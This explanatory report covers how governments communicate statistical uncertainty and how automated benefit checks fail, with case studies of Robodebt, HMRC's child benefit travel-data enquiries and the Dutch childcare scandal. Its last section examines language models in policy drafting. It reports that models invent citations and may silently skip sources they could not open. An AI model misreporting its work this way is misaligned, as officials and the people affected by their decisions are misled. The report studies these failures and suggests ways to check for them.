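The Treasury needs the range to decide how much money to hold in reserve. The head of the benefit office needs the frequency, because the range of costs does not directly show the number of claims. A range should always come with its probability, because a reader who sees only "£450 million to £760 million" may think the cost cannot fall outside it, although it does in one run in five.

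A *fan chart* shows how uncertainty grows over time. It starts with a line for past data, which spreads into shaded bands for the future. The Bank of England made these charts famous with its forecasts of inflation and growth, and Manski suggests that the CBO could use them too. But in 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended dropping the charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and received little attention even from informed observers. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios instead.

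The Bank now makes more use of scenarios. In May 2025 it published one in which weaker demand brought inflation down and another in which wage and price pressures kept it higher. Unlike a shaded band, scenarios can show readers why a forecast might be wrong and how the Bank might respond. But they usually come without probabilities, so readers may treat an unlikely scenario as a forecast or pick the one that suits them. A finance ministry setting a reserve still needs a range. Bernanke's criticism is a good reason to add scenarios, but a weaker reason to drop numerical ranges.

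Frequencies are useful for decisions about individuals, although Holst and colleagues cite evidence that percentages can be clearer. The wording "54 out of 100 people flagged" shows which group the figure describes. An official who reads that a check is "54% accurate" may think that it finds 54% of ineligible people, or that it is right about 54% of all claimants, but the figure doesn't imply either.

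### One flag for three readers

In a UK tax authority pilot of software that checks child benefit claims, 54 of every 100 people flagged turned out to be ineligible. Marking a flagged claim simply as "ineligible" leaves out the other 46, and a minister, a caseworker and a parent each need to know about them for different reasons.

The minister has to decide whether to use the check and what should happen after a flag:

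> Of 100 people flagged in the pilot, 54 were found ineligible. If we stop payments as soon as the software flags someone, we may cut off about 4,600 people who have done nothing wrong for every 10,000 flags. Results may differ outside the pilot area. We do not know from the pilot how many ineligible claims the software misses.

The caseworker has one claim to deal with and needs to know how much weight to put on the flag:

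> The software flagged this claim for checking. Of 100 people flagged in the pilot, 54 were found ineligible and 46 were not, so the flag is not proof. Check the other records we hold and contact the claimant before you change the payment, and record the evidence for your decision.

The parent needs to know what is happening to the money and how to put a mistake right:

> A computer check suggests that you may no longer be entitled to child benefit. These checks are often wrong. Of 100 people flagged in the pilot, 54 were found ineligible and 46 were not. We have not made a decision, and we will keep paying you while we check. Please send us the documents listed below, or call us if you can't.

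The last message is accurate only if the agency keeps paying, and the law may require the agency to explain more. All three versions also depend on a pilot in which someone counted the mistakes. Without a pilot, the agency should say that it doesn't know how often the flag is right, and a minister who reads this may well ask for one.

### Paralysis and exploitation

Many advisers worry that leaders who hear about uncertainty will misunderstand the advice, ignore it or put off the decision. President Lyndon Johnson, for example, supposedly told an economist who offered him a range that ranges were for cattle. Osman and others, cited by van der Bles and colleagues, argued that the push for openness about scientific uncertainty does more harm than good.

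Manski looked for psychological evidence that people can't cope with uncertainty and found little. The closest match was a clinical intolerance of uncertainty, which psychologists associate with generalised anxiety disorder. Only about 3% to 7% of people ever have that disorder, and therapy can help them. Other research suggests that people vary widely in how they respond to uncertainty, and that some enjoy it.

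There is some evidence that ranges improve decisions. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes a study in which people who saw weather maps with ranges made better decisions about precautions than those who saw single forecasts, and were as willing to use the same kind of forecast again. In the benefit office, for example, a manager who sees only the central forecast has no reason to prepare, but one who knows there is a 5% chance of too many claims can arrange for temporary staff. However, the people in the study weren't ministers, and a minister who wants to delay may use a wide range as an excuse.

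Some decision-makers just want the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to tell them whether a food is safe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* points out that "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty. If the decision-makers define that level first, scientists can give them a plain yes or no. A minister could likewise decide in advance to approve the benefit if there is at least a 90% chance that it will cost less than £800 million. The forecast meets that test, so she can approve the benefit even though its exact cost is uncertain.

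The danger that opponents will exploit uncertainty is better documented. The National Academies describe how the tobacco industry argued that the health effects of smoking were uncertain, and how journalists had to learn not to overstate doubt by giving both sides equal weight. Public attitudes may matter less than officials fear. In one of their experiments, van der Bles and colleagues gave about 1,050 people in the UK an article about migration. People who disliked immigration already trusted the figures less, but adding a range affected them no differently from anyone else. However, nobody in the experiment was attacking the figures, so it provides little evidence of how people would respond to a range during a hostile campaign.

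If an agency leaves out the uncertainty, opponents can attack it on different grounds when its exact figure turns out to be wrong. Leaving out the uncertainty also makes disputes harder to settle. In 2026 Northwestern University quoted Manski as saying that both mainstream and contrarian camps in the climate debate claim more certainty than the science supports.

An agency can protect itself better by saying what the range rules out. One of the articles in the experiments reported that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. A critic can fairly say that the fall may have been tiny, but the figures give little support to a claim that unemployment rose. The pandemic forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081, and the estimate for the week before was 555. Because this range included 555, the statisticians could not honestly say whether deaths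 would go up or down, and a minister who announced a rise would have been easy for the opposition to attack.

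## How one error becomes thousands of wrong decisions

In the 2024 child benefit pilot described earlier, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Figures in the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) imply that the check wrongly flagged only about 1% of eligible claimants. Nearly half of its flags were still wrong, because few claimants were ineligible. When HMRC extended the check to the whole country in 2025, it dropped a safeguard and stopped payments to about 14,000 eligible families within three months.

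### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency checks 1,000,000 people, of whom 1% are ineligible for a benefit. The check catches 90% of the ineligible people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 15% of the flags are right. The general formula is

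share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of ineligible people the check catches, and *f* is the share of eligible people it wrongly flags. Catching every ineligible person would raise the result only to 17%. To make half the flags right, the agency would have to cut *f* from 5% to 0.9%. If 10% of the people were ineligible instead of 1%, the original check would be right about two-thirds of its flags.

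The check classifies 95% of people correctly, but one that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly.

A second check helps a great deal if it uses different information. Suppose staff compare the flags with payroll records, and this clears 80% of the eligible people and 5% of the ineligible ones. That leaves 9,900 wrong flags and 8,550 right ones, so 46% of the remaining flags are right. Running the original data through the software again would clear nobody, because it would repeat the same mistakes.

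### When errors share a cause

If an agency makes 10,000 decisions and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, it will usually make between 455 and 545 errors.

Decisions that depend on the same rule, model or data tend to go wrong together (*correlated error*). If *p* is the chance that a decision is wrong and *r* is the correlation between any two errors, the variance of the number of errors in *n* decisions is

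*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The part in square brackets equals 1 when the errors are independent. Otherwise it grows with the number of decisions. The table shows the standard deviation for the agency's 10,000 decisions.

| Correlation *r* | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 219 |
| 0.17 | 500 | 900 |
| 1 | 500 | 2,179 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by comparing a few pairs of cases, but it makes the agency's error rate as unpredictable as it would be with only 99 independent decisions. When *r* is 1, there is a 5% chance that every decision is wrong and a 95% chance that none is. Taking on more cases doesn't solve the problem, because the variance of the error rate falls towards *rp*(1 − *p*) rather than zero as *n* grows.

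A correlation of 0.17 could easily arise. Suppose a dataset the agency relies on has a one-in-ten chance of containing a serious fault. Without the fault, 2% of decisions are wrong, and with it, 32% are. The average is still 5%, but the agency will make either about 200 errors or about 3,200, and almost never 500. Staff hired to correct 500 errors a year would have too little to do in most years and far too much in the others.

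Correlated errors can be easier to correct than unrelated ones. A single test case may expose a bad rule, which a programmer can then fix for everybody, whereas staff have to find unrelated mistakes one at a time. An agency loses this advantage if it treats each complaint as a separate dispute.

### Robodebt's false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much income support. The government began it as a pilot in 2015, expanded it, and stopped it in November 2019. The department responsible took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher, the scheme treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

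Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, reports this correctly, and receives A$600 each fortnight. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Under a simplified version of the real rule, the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. She earns A$26,000 in the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | Out of work | In work |
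|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Correct payment | A$600 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Payment implied by the average | A$200 | A$200 |
| What she received | A$600 | A$0 |

In each fortnight without work she appears to have received A$400 too much, so averaging creates a debt of 13 × A$400 = A$5,200. That is two-thirds of the A$7,800 she had rightly received. By the same average, she would have been entitled to A$200 in each fortnight she worked, but she didn't claim then, so those amounts aren't subtracted from the debt.

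The calculation would have been right if she had earned the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who studied averaging for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits have earnings that vary during the year. Students are one example, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The errors didn't cancel out. When someone has correctly received the full rate, averaging can make her entitlement look smaller but never larger.

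People then had to prove that they did not owe the money. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, they often needed bank statements and payslips from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand these documents itself. This reversal of the burden of proof caused much of the harm. If the department had needed evidence of each fortnight's earnings before it raised a debt, staff could have used averaging only to decide whose records to check.

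The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with wide legal powers, made 57 recommendations. Its report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The law required the department running the scheme to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight. The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable" method came into use, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed. In extracts published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she criticised how rushed the scheme was, how little interest there had been in whether it was legal, and how unreasonable it was to ask people to establish their earnings from up to five years before when nobody had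 warned them to keep records. When the Ombudsman raised doubts in 2018 about the legality of averaging earnings, officials deflected them.

The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people, and that the inquiry heard it had led to at least three suicides. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The scheme was meant to save about A$1.7 billion, but the government cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion of debts.

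In 2022 the victims received about A$112 million from an earlier class action. Their lawyers appealed for more after the inquiry uncovered evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people registered for a share (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), so the average payment will be about A$3,800. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped. Working out what each person lost takes much longer than ending the use of averages.

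### The missing payroll check

HMRC pays child benefit to around 6.9 million families. Until a child turns 16, parents do not have to confirm that they are still eligible, so a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving payments for years. To find these families, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which looked for people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

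The Home Office relied mainly on details that passengers give airlines before they fly. It therefore flagged people who had cancelled a trip, and others who had flown out but returned by ferry or train. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* describes one mother who missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, and another who had no passport. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

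In the pilot, HMRC's experienced compliance staff first searched payroll records for signs that a flagged person was still working in the UK. This cleared 527 of the 4,183 matches they investigated, and those people never heard from HMRC. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff in the full rollout too, but they weren't available in time. It brought in temporary staff, decided the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved the check to the end of the process. *Child Benefit*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2026), described this as an attempt to "streamline" the process. HMRC made the change at a staff workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risks, and it had no single senior official in charge who could have objected.

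HMRC made another change by accident. The pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout covered five years. This made the check more likely to flag a parent for an absence that had ended before the child was born. Although the matches had changed, the Home Office was flagging about the same proportion of claimants as before, so HMRC discovered the mistake only after the rollout had begun.

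HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025, and each time it suspended the family's payments before asking them anything. It says staff, not software, made these decisions. But the staff all followed the same procedure and used the same data, so they were as likely as software to repeat the same error across many cases.

The warnings came too late to prevent most of the harm. HMRC opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks. It then expanded quickly, before many of those families had finished sending in their evidence. By mid-October the number of calls showed that something was wrong, but in the week beginning 20 October HMRC opened another 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. It paused new enquiries at the end of the month. The Home Office had sent more than 40,000 matches, so without the pause another 14,000 or so families might have lost their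 payments.

Northern Ireland shows how a pilot can miss a correlated error. Many people there fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, then drive home across a border where nobody records their arrival. HMRC eventually confirmed that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants it investigated, or 90%, were eligible. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that an official told MPs the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which the official suggested was too few to reveal the problem. This excuse is not very convincing, because anyone familiar with the area could have predicted the problem without any data, and 140 cases should be enough to notice an error rate near 90% if somebody looks at them separately.

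### Keeping the denominators straight

The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the rollout by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including the people cleared by payroll checks.

| Outcome, as of April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
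| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the payroll check cannot by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both figures include the people whom payroll records cleared. HMRC attributes the fall to a rule introduced in the autumn that let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. The auditors agree that this probably made it easier to pass. The longer look-back may also have brought in more eligible families. The fall is therefore a poor measure of how much worse the flags had become.

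If HMRC had done the payroll check first, the 5,327 families it eventually cleared would have kept their money. The other 8,829 eligible families might well have lost their payments under the pilot's rules too, because HMRC also suspended payments at the start of every enquiry then. More than half of the wrongful suspensions came from the policy of stopping the money before asking questions. HMRC had justified that policy by pointing out that it found the claimant ineligible in 61% of the pilot's enquiries. This figure is higher than 54% because it leaves out the people cleared by the payroll check. The same calculation for the rollout gives 49%.

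The National Audit Office's press notice says that "over 8000" eligible claimants had their payments suspended. That number appears to exclude the 5,327, whose payments HMRC had also stopped. Together, the two groups total 14,156.

Newspapers at first reported even higher error rates. The Detail reported 63%, which was the share of all 23,794 cases that HMRC had confirmed as eligible by 30 November 2025. In January, HMRC gave MPs a figure of 71%, which was the same measure a month later. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), has since published corrected figures for each month in a letter to MPs.

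| | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, first reported | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 |
| December 2025, first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 |
| December 2025, corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

HMRC made a recording error. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that HMRC's early totals included cases staff had assessed but never opened as enquiries. The correction lowers the number of eligible people in December from 17,048 to about 12,800.

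The early figures were also misleading because eligible families' cases tended to close first. These families wanted their money back and could often prove quickly that they were eligible, while HMRC had to wait for people who never replied. In December only 8% of closed cases had found the family ineligible. By February the figure was 41%, and it has since fallen to 39% as some people won reconsiderations. Critics who said in December that HMRC had found only 4.3% of the families to be claiming wrongly were counting thousands of unfinished cases in the total.

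The final figures are uncertain too. HMRC ends the benefit of people who don't respond, and some of them may be eligible parents who missed the letter or, like the mother without a passport, thought it was a scam. Some ineligible people may also have kept their payments by giving false answers on the phone. Nobody has published a count of either group.

### Savings and a slower second attempt

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected from the first year. The savings came from about 9,300 claimants who were not entitled to the benefit, but eligible families also went without income for weeks or months, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation. HMRC regards the low total as a sign that few people were badly affected, but it paid only those who could show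 financial loss or distress. It also couldn't tell the auditors how long families had waited on average for their payments to be restored.

HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026, with 50 new ones a week. Staff now check payroll records first, the Home Office uses ferry and rail data as well as flights, and HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic. Most importantly, families have at least a month to answer before HMRC suspends anything. An eligible parent who replies in time still has to fill in a form but loses no money, so a false positive does much less harm than before.

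By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants, but that share could still change a lot, as it did in the first rollout when the slower cases finished. Marks expects total savings to fall short of the government's £350 million forecast. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to look further back in the travel records, this time deliberately and with a check to exclude absences that ended before the family's claim began.

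### The Dutch benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, one office could pass an unproven suspicion about a family's childcare benefit to another. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and later asked parents to prove what they had spent. From 2013 it used a model trained on applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. Staff examined the new applications with the highest risk scores, without knowing why the model had selected them. Until 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

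Other parents came under suspicion because of their childminder. When investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped the benefits of all its customers. In the best-known case, this happened to about 300 families. Their cases were correlated, even though no algorithm had picked them out, because one belief about the agency determined what happened to every family.

An all-or-nothing repayment rule made these suspicions ruinous. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €10,000. The parents should pay the other €2,000 but can prove only €1,800 of that. Under a proportionate rule, the tax authority would reclaim the benefit on the missing €200 of costs, about €167. In such cases, it reclaimed the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this reading of the law for years, but in October 2019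 it held that the authority could set a smaller repayment.

The tax authority also decided that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. It refused these parents an ordinary repayment plan and usually would not cooperate when they sought help with their debts. Separately, it kept a register of suspected fraud, known as FSV, with more than 270,000 people on it. Many of them did not know they were on it. Information from the register reached other public bodies, where officials had little way to check whether anyone had confirmed the suspicion.

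When several offices rely on one entry, they can appear to have reached the same view independently. If three offices each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest person, all three will do so in 1 in 8,000 cases, but if two of them copy the first, all three will do so in 1 in 20. The risk also exists in the UK, where the Department for Work and Pensions is considering whether to use the Home Office's travel data to check its own benefits. Mistakes in that data could then cost the same family several payments at once.

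A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. By 2025 roughly 70,000 parents had applied for redress, and the authorities had recognised about 40,000 of them as victims. According to the national statistics office, the authorities placed more than 2,000 victims' children in care between 2015 and 2022. But when the office compared victims with similar families, it found no sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely overall, though debt may still have contributed in particular families.

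The affair was only partly an algorithm scandal, though people often call it one. The model influenced which parents had to prove their claims, and because it used nationality, that burden fell unfairly on some of them. But even a perfectly fair model would have sent parents into a system that could demand a year's benefit back over one missing receipt. Officials chose to interpret the law that way, and judges upheld the interpretation. Officials also decided to stop whole groups of payments and to withhold repayment plans. Under a proportionate rule, most of the model's mistakes would have led to some paperwork for parents.

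Software played an even smaller part in the reasoning behind Robodebt. A clerk with a calculator following the same instructions would have produced the same A$5,200 debt. Automation allowed the government to issue hundreds of thousands of such debts without anyone looking at a payslip. To remove this serious effect, officials would have had to abandon averaging or go back to collecting evidence, because a more accurate computer wouldn't have helped.

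### Decisions that become data

An agency often trains its next model on its own past decisions. Robodebt recorded debts against people who had no way to disprove them. HMRC's figures for ineligible claimants include people who never answered a letter. The Dutch model learned from staff's earlier judgements about which applications were incorrect, and under the rules of the time a small gap in the paperwork could make an application incorrect. A model trained on records like these will partly predict who has trouble with paperwork.

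Suppose an agency sends letters to 1,000 people in each of two groups. In each group, 20 people (2%) are ineligible, and the agency correctly identifies all of them. It also records eligible people as ineligible if they don't reply. Of the 980 eligible people in each group, 5% fail to reply in group A and 20% in group B, where people move house more often. The agency therefore records 20 + 49 = 69 people as ineligible in group A and 20 + 196 = 216 in group B.

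The next year, it divides its 2,000 letters between the groups in proportion to the cases it recorded the year before.

| | Letters to A | Letters to B | Recorded ineligible | Really ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 285 | 40 |
| Year 2 | 484 | 1,516 | 361 | 40 |
| Year 3 | 185 | 1,815 | 405 | 40 |

By the third year, 91% of the letters go to group B, although the two groups are equally likely to be ineligible. The agency still finds 40 ineligible people a year, but each year it wrongly cuts off more eligible people. Yet its results seem to improve, because the share of letters that appear to identify an ineligible person rises from 14% to 20%. As in the earlier example of arrest records, testing the model on the agency's own data would not expose the problem.

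Real agencies rarely allocate all their checks by a formula as crude as the one in this example. Appeals may also correct some of the records, if someone updates the training data when a claimant wins. But appeals are less likely to help here, because a person who didn't answer the first letter may not appeal either.

The agency could break the loop more reliably by recording why each case ended, so that "no reply" never counts as proof of ineligibility. It should also check some people at random, as DWP does with advances, and phone or visit those who don't answer. With a large enough sample, it would find that about 2% were ineligible in each group.

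## Language models in policy analysis and drafting

In the Robodebt and child benefit cases, the harm began with a bad rule or incomplete data. A mistake can also enter earlier, in the papers that officials and ministers read before choosing a rule. Language models now help write some of those papers.

### What officials use the models for

The best-documented use is sorting replies to public consultations. The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some get more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which the Incubator for AI, a government unit, tested its own tool, Consult. Consult first groups the responses to each question into themes. The policy team edits the list of themes, and a language model then marks which ones appear in each response. The Department for Transport developed a similar tool, CAT, with the Alan Turing Institute. The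 department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that CAT has analysed 200,000 responses and estimates that it saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation.

Officials also use models to prepare briefings. More than 5,000 UK officials used Redbox, a government tool for summarising documents and drafting briefings, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). The government has since stopped developing it. In Australia, the employment department let the consultancy Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the computer code behind the Targeted Compliance Framework.

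Governments publish less information about using language models to review evidence or draft rules. Several known or suspected cases became public only because an outsider looked up the references.

### How an invented source spreads

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. References follow a strict pattern, so a model can easily produce one with a real author, a real journal and a suitable title for an article that nobody wrote. Suppose an analyst is forecasting the cost of the new benefit from the earlier example:

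1. She asks a model how much reminder letters increase take-up. It answers 12 percentage points and cites an article that doesn't exist, or a real one that measured something else.
2. The model puts the figure into a fluent summary, where it looks like the well-supported figures around it.
3. A colleague cuts the summary down to a one-page briefing and leaves out the references.
4. The minister approves the letters, and the policy document repeats the figure.
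5. A year later, another department cites the policy document to justify letters of its own.

Anyone who checks the last reference will find a real government document that contains the figure. The mistake was easier to catch at the start, when a search for the article would have found nothing.

Deloitte's report on the Australian framework, dated 4 July 2025, included errors introduced by generative AI tools. The Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025) contains the firm's explanation. Shortly before delivering the report, staff gave the tools a list of sources and some draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in a standard style. Staff also used the tools to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case about a Robodebt debt. They reviewed the results but caught only some of the errors.

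The letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025) describe the errors missed in the report. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. An article credited to Carolyn Adams does not appear to exist either. The report also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and used it to support a point about modular software design. According to the journalist who contacted the department, Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on benefits. The report's summary of the court case also contained errors.

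A welfare academic noticed the problems, and the journalist raised them with the department seven weeks after the date on the report. The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587. It also complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, although Deloitte had assured the finance department that it had told them. In its apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

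Deloitte insisted that the corrections did not change its findings. This is plausible for the findings about the computer code, because Deloitte says the errors arose while staff were preparing the text for publication. Readers have less reason to trust the legal discussion, because they rely on its footnotes to check the argument. Deloitte also missed some mistakes in its first correction. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records a further corrected version in February 2026.

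### Invented sources in 2026

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, as iAfrica reports, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. News24 found fictitious references in the draft. At least six of its 67 academic citations were fictitious, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, published by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that it included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026).

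The false references may have had little influence on the policy. The law firm Fasken expects the policy's general direction to survive, because the draft built on a 2024 framework that is still in place (Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026)). But the minister had to stop a public consultation with more than six weeks left.

A case in the United States had more direct consequences. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, for which Congress had provided $101 million that year. Among other things, projects had to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Its notices cited seven articles. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued and submitted evidence that five of the seven did not exist as cited. Two appeared to be entirely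 invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals.

In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and blocked the new conditions while the case continues. He did not establish that anyone had used AI. He also found that the conditions were probably too vague and that the department had not explained why it was changing its policy, so he would probably have blocked the conditions even if the citations had been accurate.

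HHS had also cancelled 53 of the programme's 67 existing grants at the end of June. The judge did not order HHS to restore them (South Seattle Emerald, *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, 2026). HealthDay's headline, *Community health grants spared for now* (2026), is therefore misleading.

Other official documents have also contained faulty citations. In a 2025 White House report on children's health, at least 21 of the 522 footnotes led to dead web pages, and several of the cited studies did not exist. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were incorrect. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes another Deloitte report, for a Canadian province, that attributed fake studies to real researchers.

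No reliable error rate can be calculated from these cases. A dead link may once have led to a genuine study, and nobody has counted the government documents that officials wrote with a model's help and checked properly. Deloitte's in-house tool also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models.

### Estimating a model's uncertainty

The simplest way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to ask it how likely its answer is to be right. An agency can test whether these probabilities are calibrated by checking a sample of the claims, as it would for a risk score. But the model generates the probability in the same way as the claim, so it may assign a 90% probability to an article it invented.

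Language models also tend to prefer their own output to other work, so an official who has a model draft a briefing should not rely on the same model to grade it.

A stated probability also doesn't show whether the model left work undone. If a model asked to summarise 40 studies cannot open three of them and doesn't mention this, the official will think the summary covers all 40. An agency could tell the model to list every file it could not open, and then check the studies it used against the original 40.

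Some systems also show the probability that the model gave to each piece of text as it wrote. DfT tested whether these probabilities could show how certain CAT was about each theme, but decided that *bootstrap* intervals were more practical and easier to understand. In its usual form, a bootstrap repeatedly draws random sets of responses from the original ones and recalculates the share that mention a theme. The interval reflects variation between responses, but not mistakes the model makes consistently. Suppose 20% of 10,000 responses raise an objection and the model misses a fifth of those objections. The estimated share will be 16%, with an interval of about 15.3% to 16.7%, which excludes the true figure.

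Officials can also ask the same question several times, or ask several models, and see whether the answers agree. If a model names a different article each time, an official has good reason to doubt that any of them exists. Repetition can improve accuracy too. DfT found that CAT did better when several models voted on each theme. If three models are each wrong on 20% of responses, the majority is wrong on only about 10% when their mistakes are independent, but still on 20% when they all misread the same responses.

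A model can also be consistent without being right. DfT cites a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues in which two runs of ChatGPT, set to give less varied answers, agreed about 97% of the time when classifying text, compared with about 79% for trained human annotators. ChatGPT was also more accurate than online crowd-workers on several of the tasks, but the researchers needed a separate set of human classifications to show this.

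The most reliable way to check references is to look them up, which doesn't take long. If six of 67 references are fake, an official who looks up 20 at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one, and finding one is reason enough to check the rest. Searching for titles won't show whether a real article supports the claim it is cited for, so someone also has to read the sources that matter most to the decision.

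Software can help compare texts, but it makes mistakes. A 2024 study by Francis and colleagues, also cited by DfT, used a language model to check whether themes found by software matched those found by people. The model's checks scored 0.81 on F1, the measure used in the Dutch birth competition, on which 1 is perfect. That is good enough for a first check of a long document, but not for deciding whether a minister can rely on a particular claim.

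### Testing consultation tools against people

The evidence for consultation tools is more favourable. It comes from tests in which researchers treated the human reviewers' choice of themes as correct and measured how closely the tool matched it.

| Test | What the reviewers did | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, blind test | Marked themes without seeing the tool's answers | 0.75 |
| CAT, live consultations | Corrected the tool's answers | 0.93 |
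| Consult, Scottish consultation | Corrected the tool's answers | 0.76 |
| Consult, DWP consultation | Corrected the tool's answers | 0.82 |

The blind test is the most informative, because the tool could not influence the reviewers. CAT also drew up its own list of themes, which included about 75% of those that people had found. Where DfT could compare two human reviewers, CAT generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that CAT can match human work on common themes, and it suggests that CAT falls short of a perfect score partly because of real differences of opinion.

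DfT also reports that CAT and the reviewers agreed on more than 92% of their decisions, but a tool can have a high agreement rate without identifying themes well. If there are 20 themes and each response mentions two, a tool that never marked any theme would still agree with the reviewers on 90% of decisions.

The largest test of Consult used a DWP consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. Reviewers left Consult's answers unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical answers for 65%. The F1 score was 0.82 between Consult and a reviewer, and 0.71 between two reviewers. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

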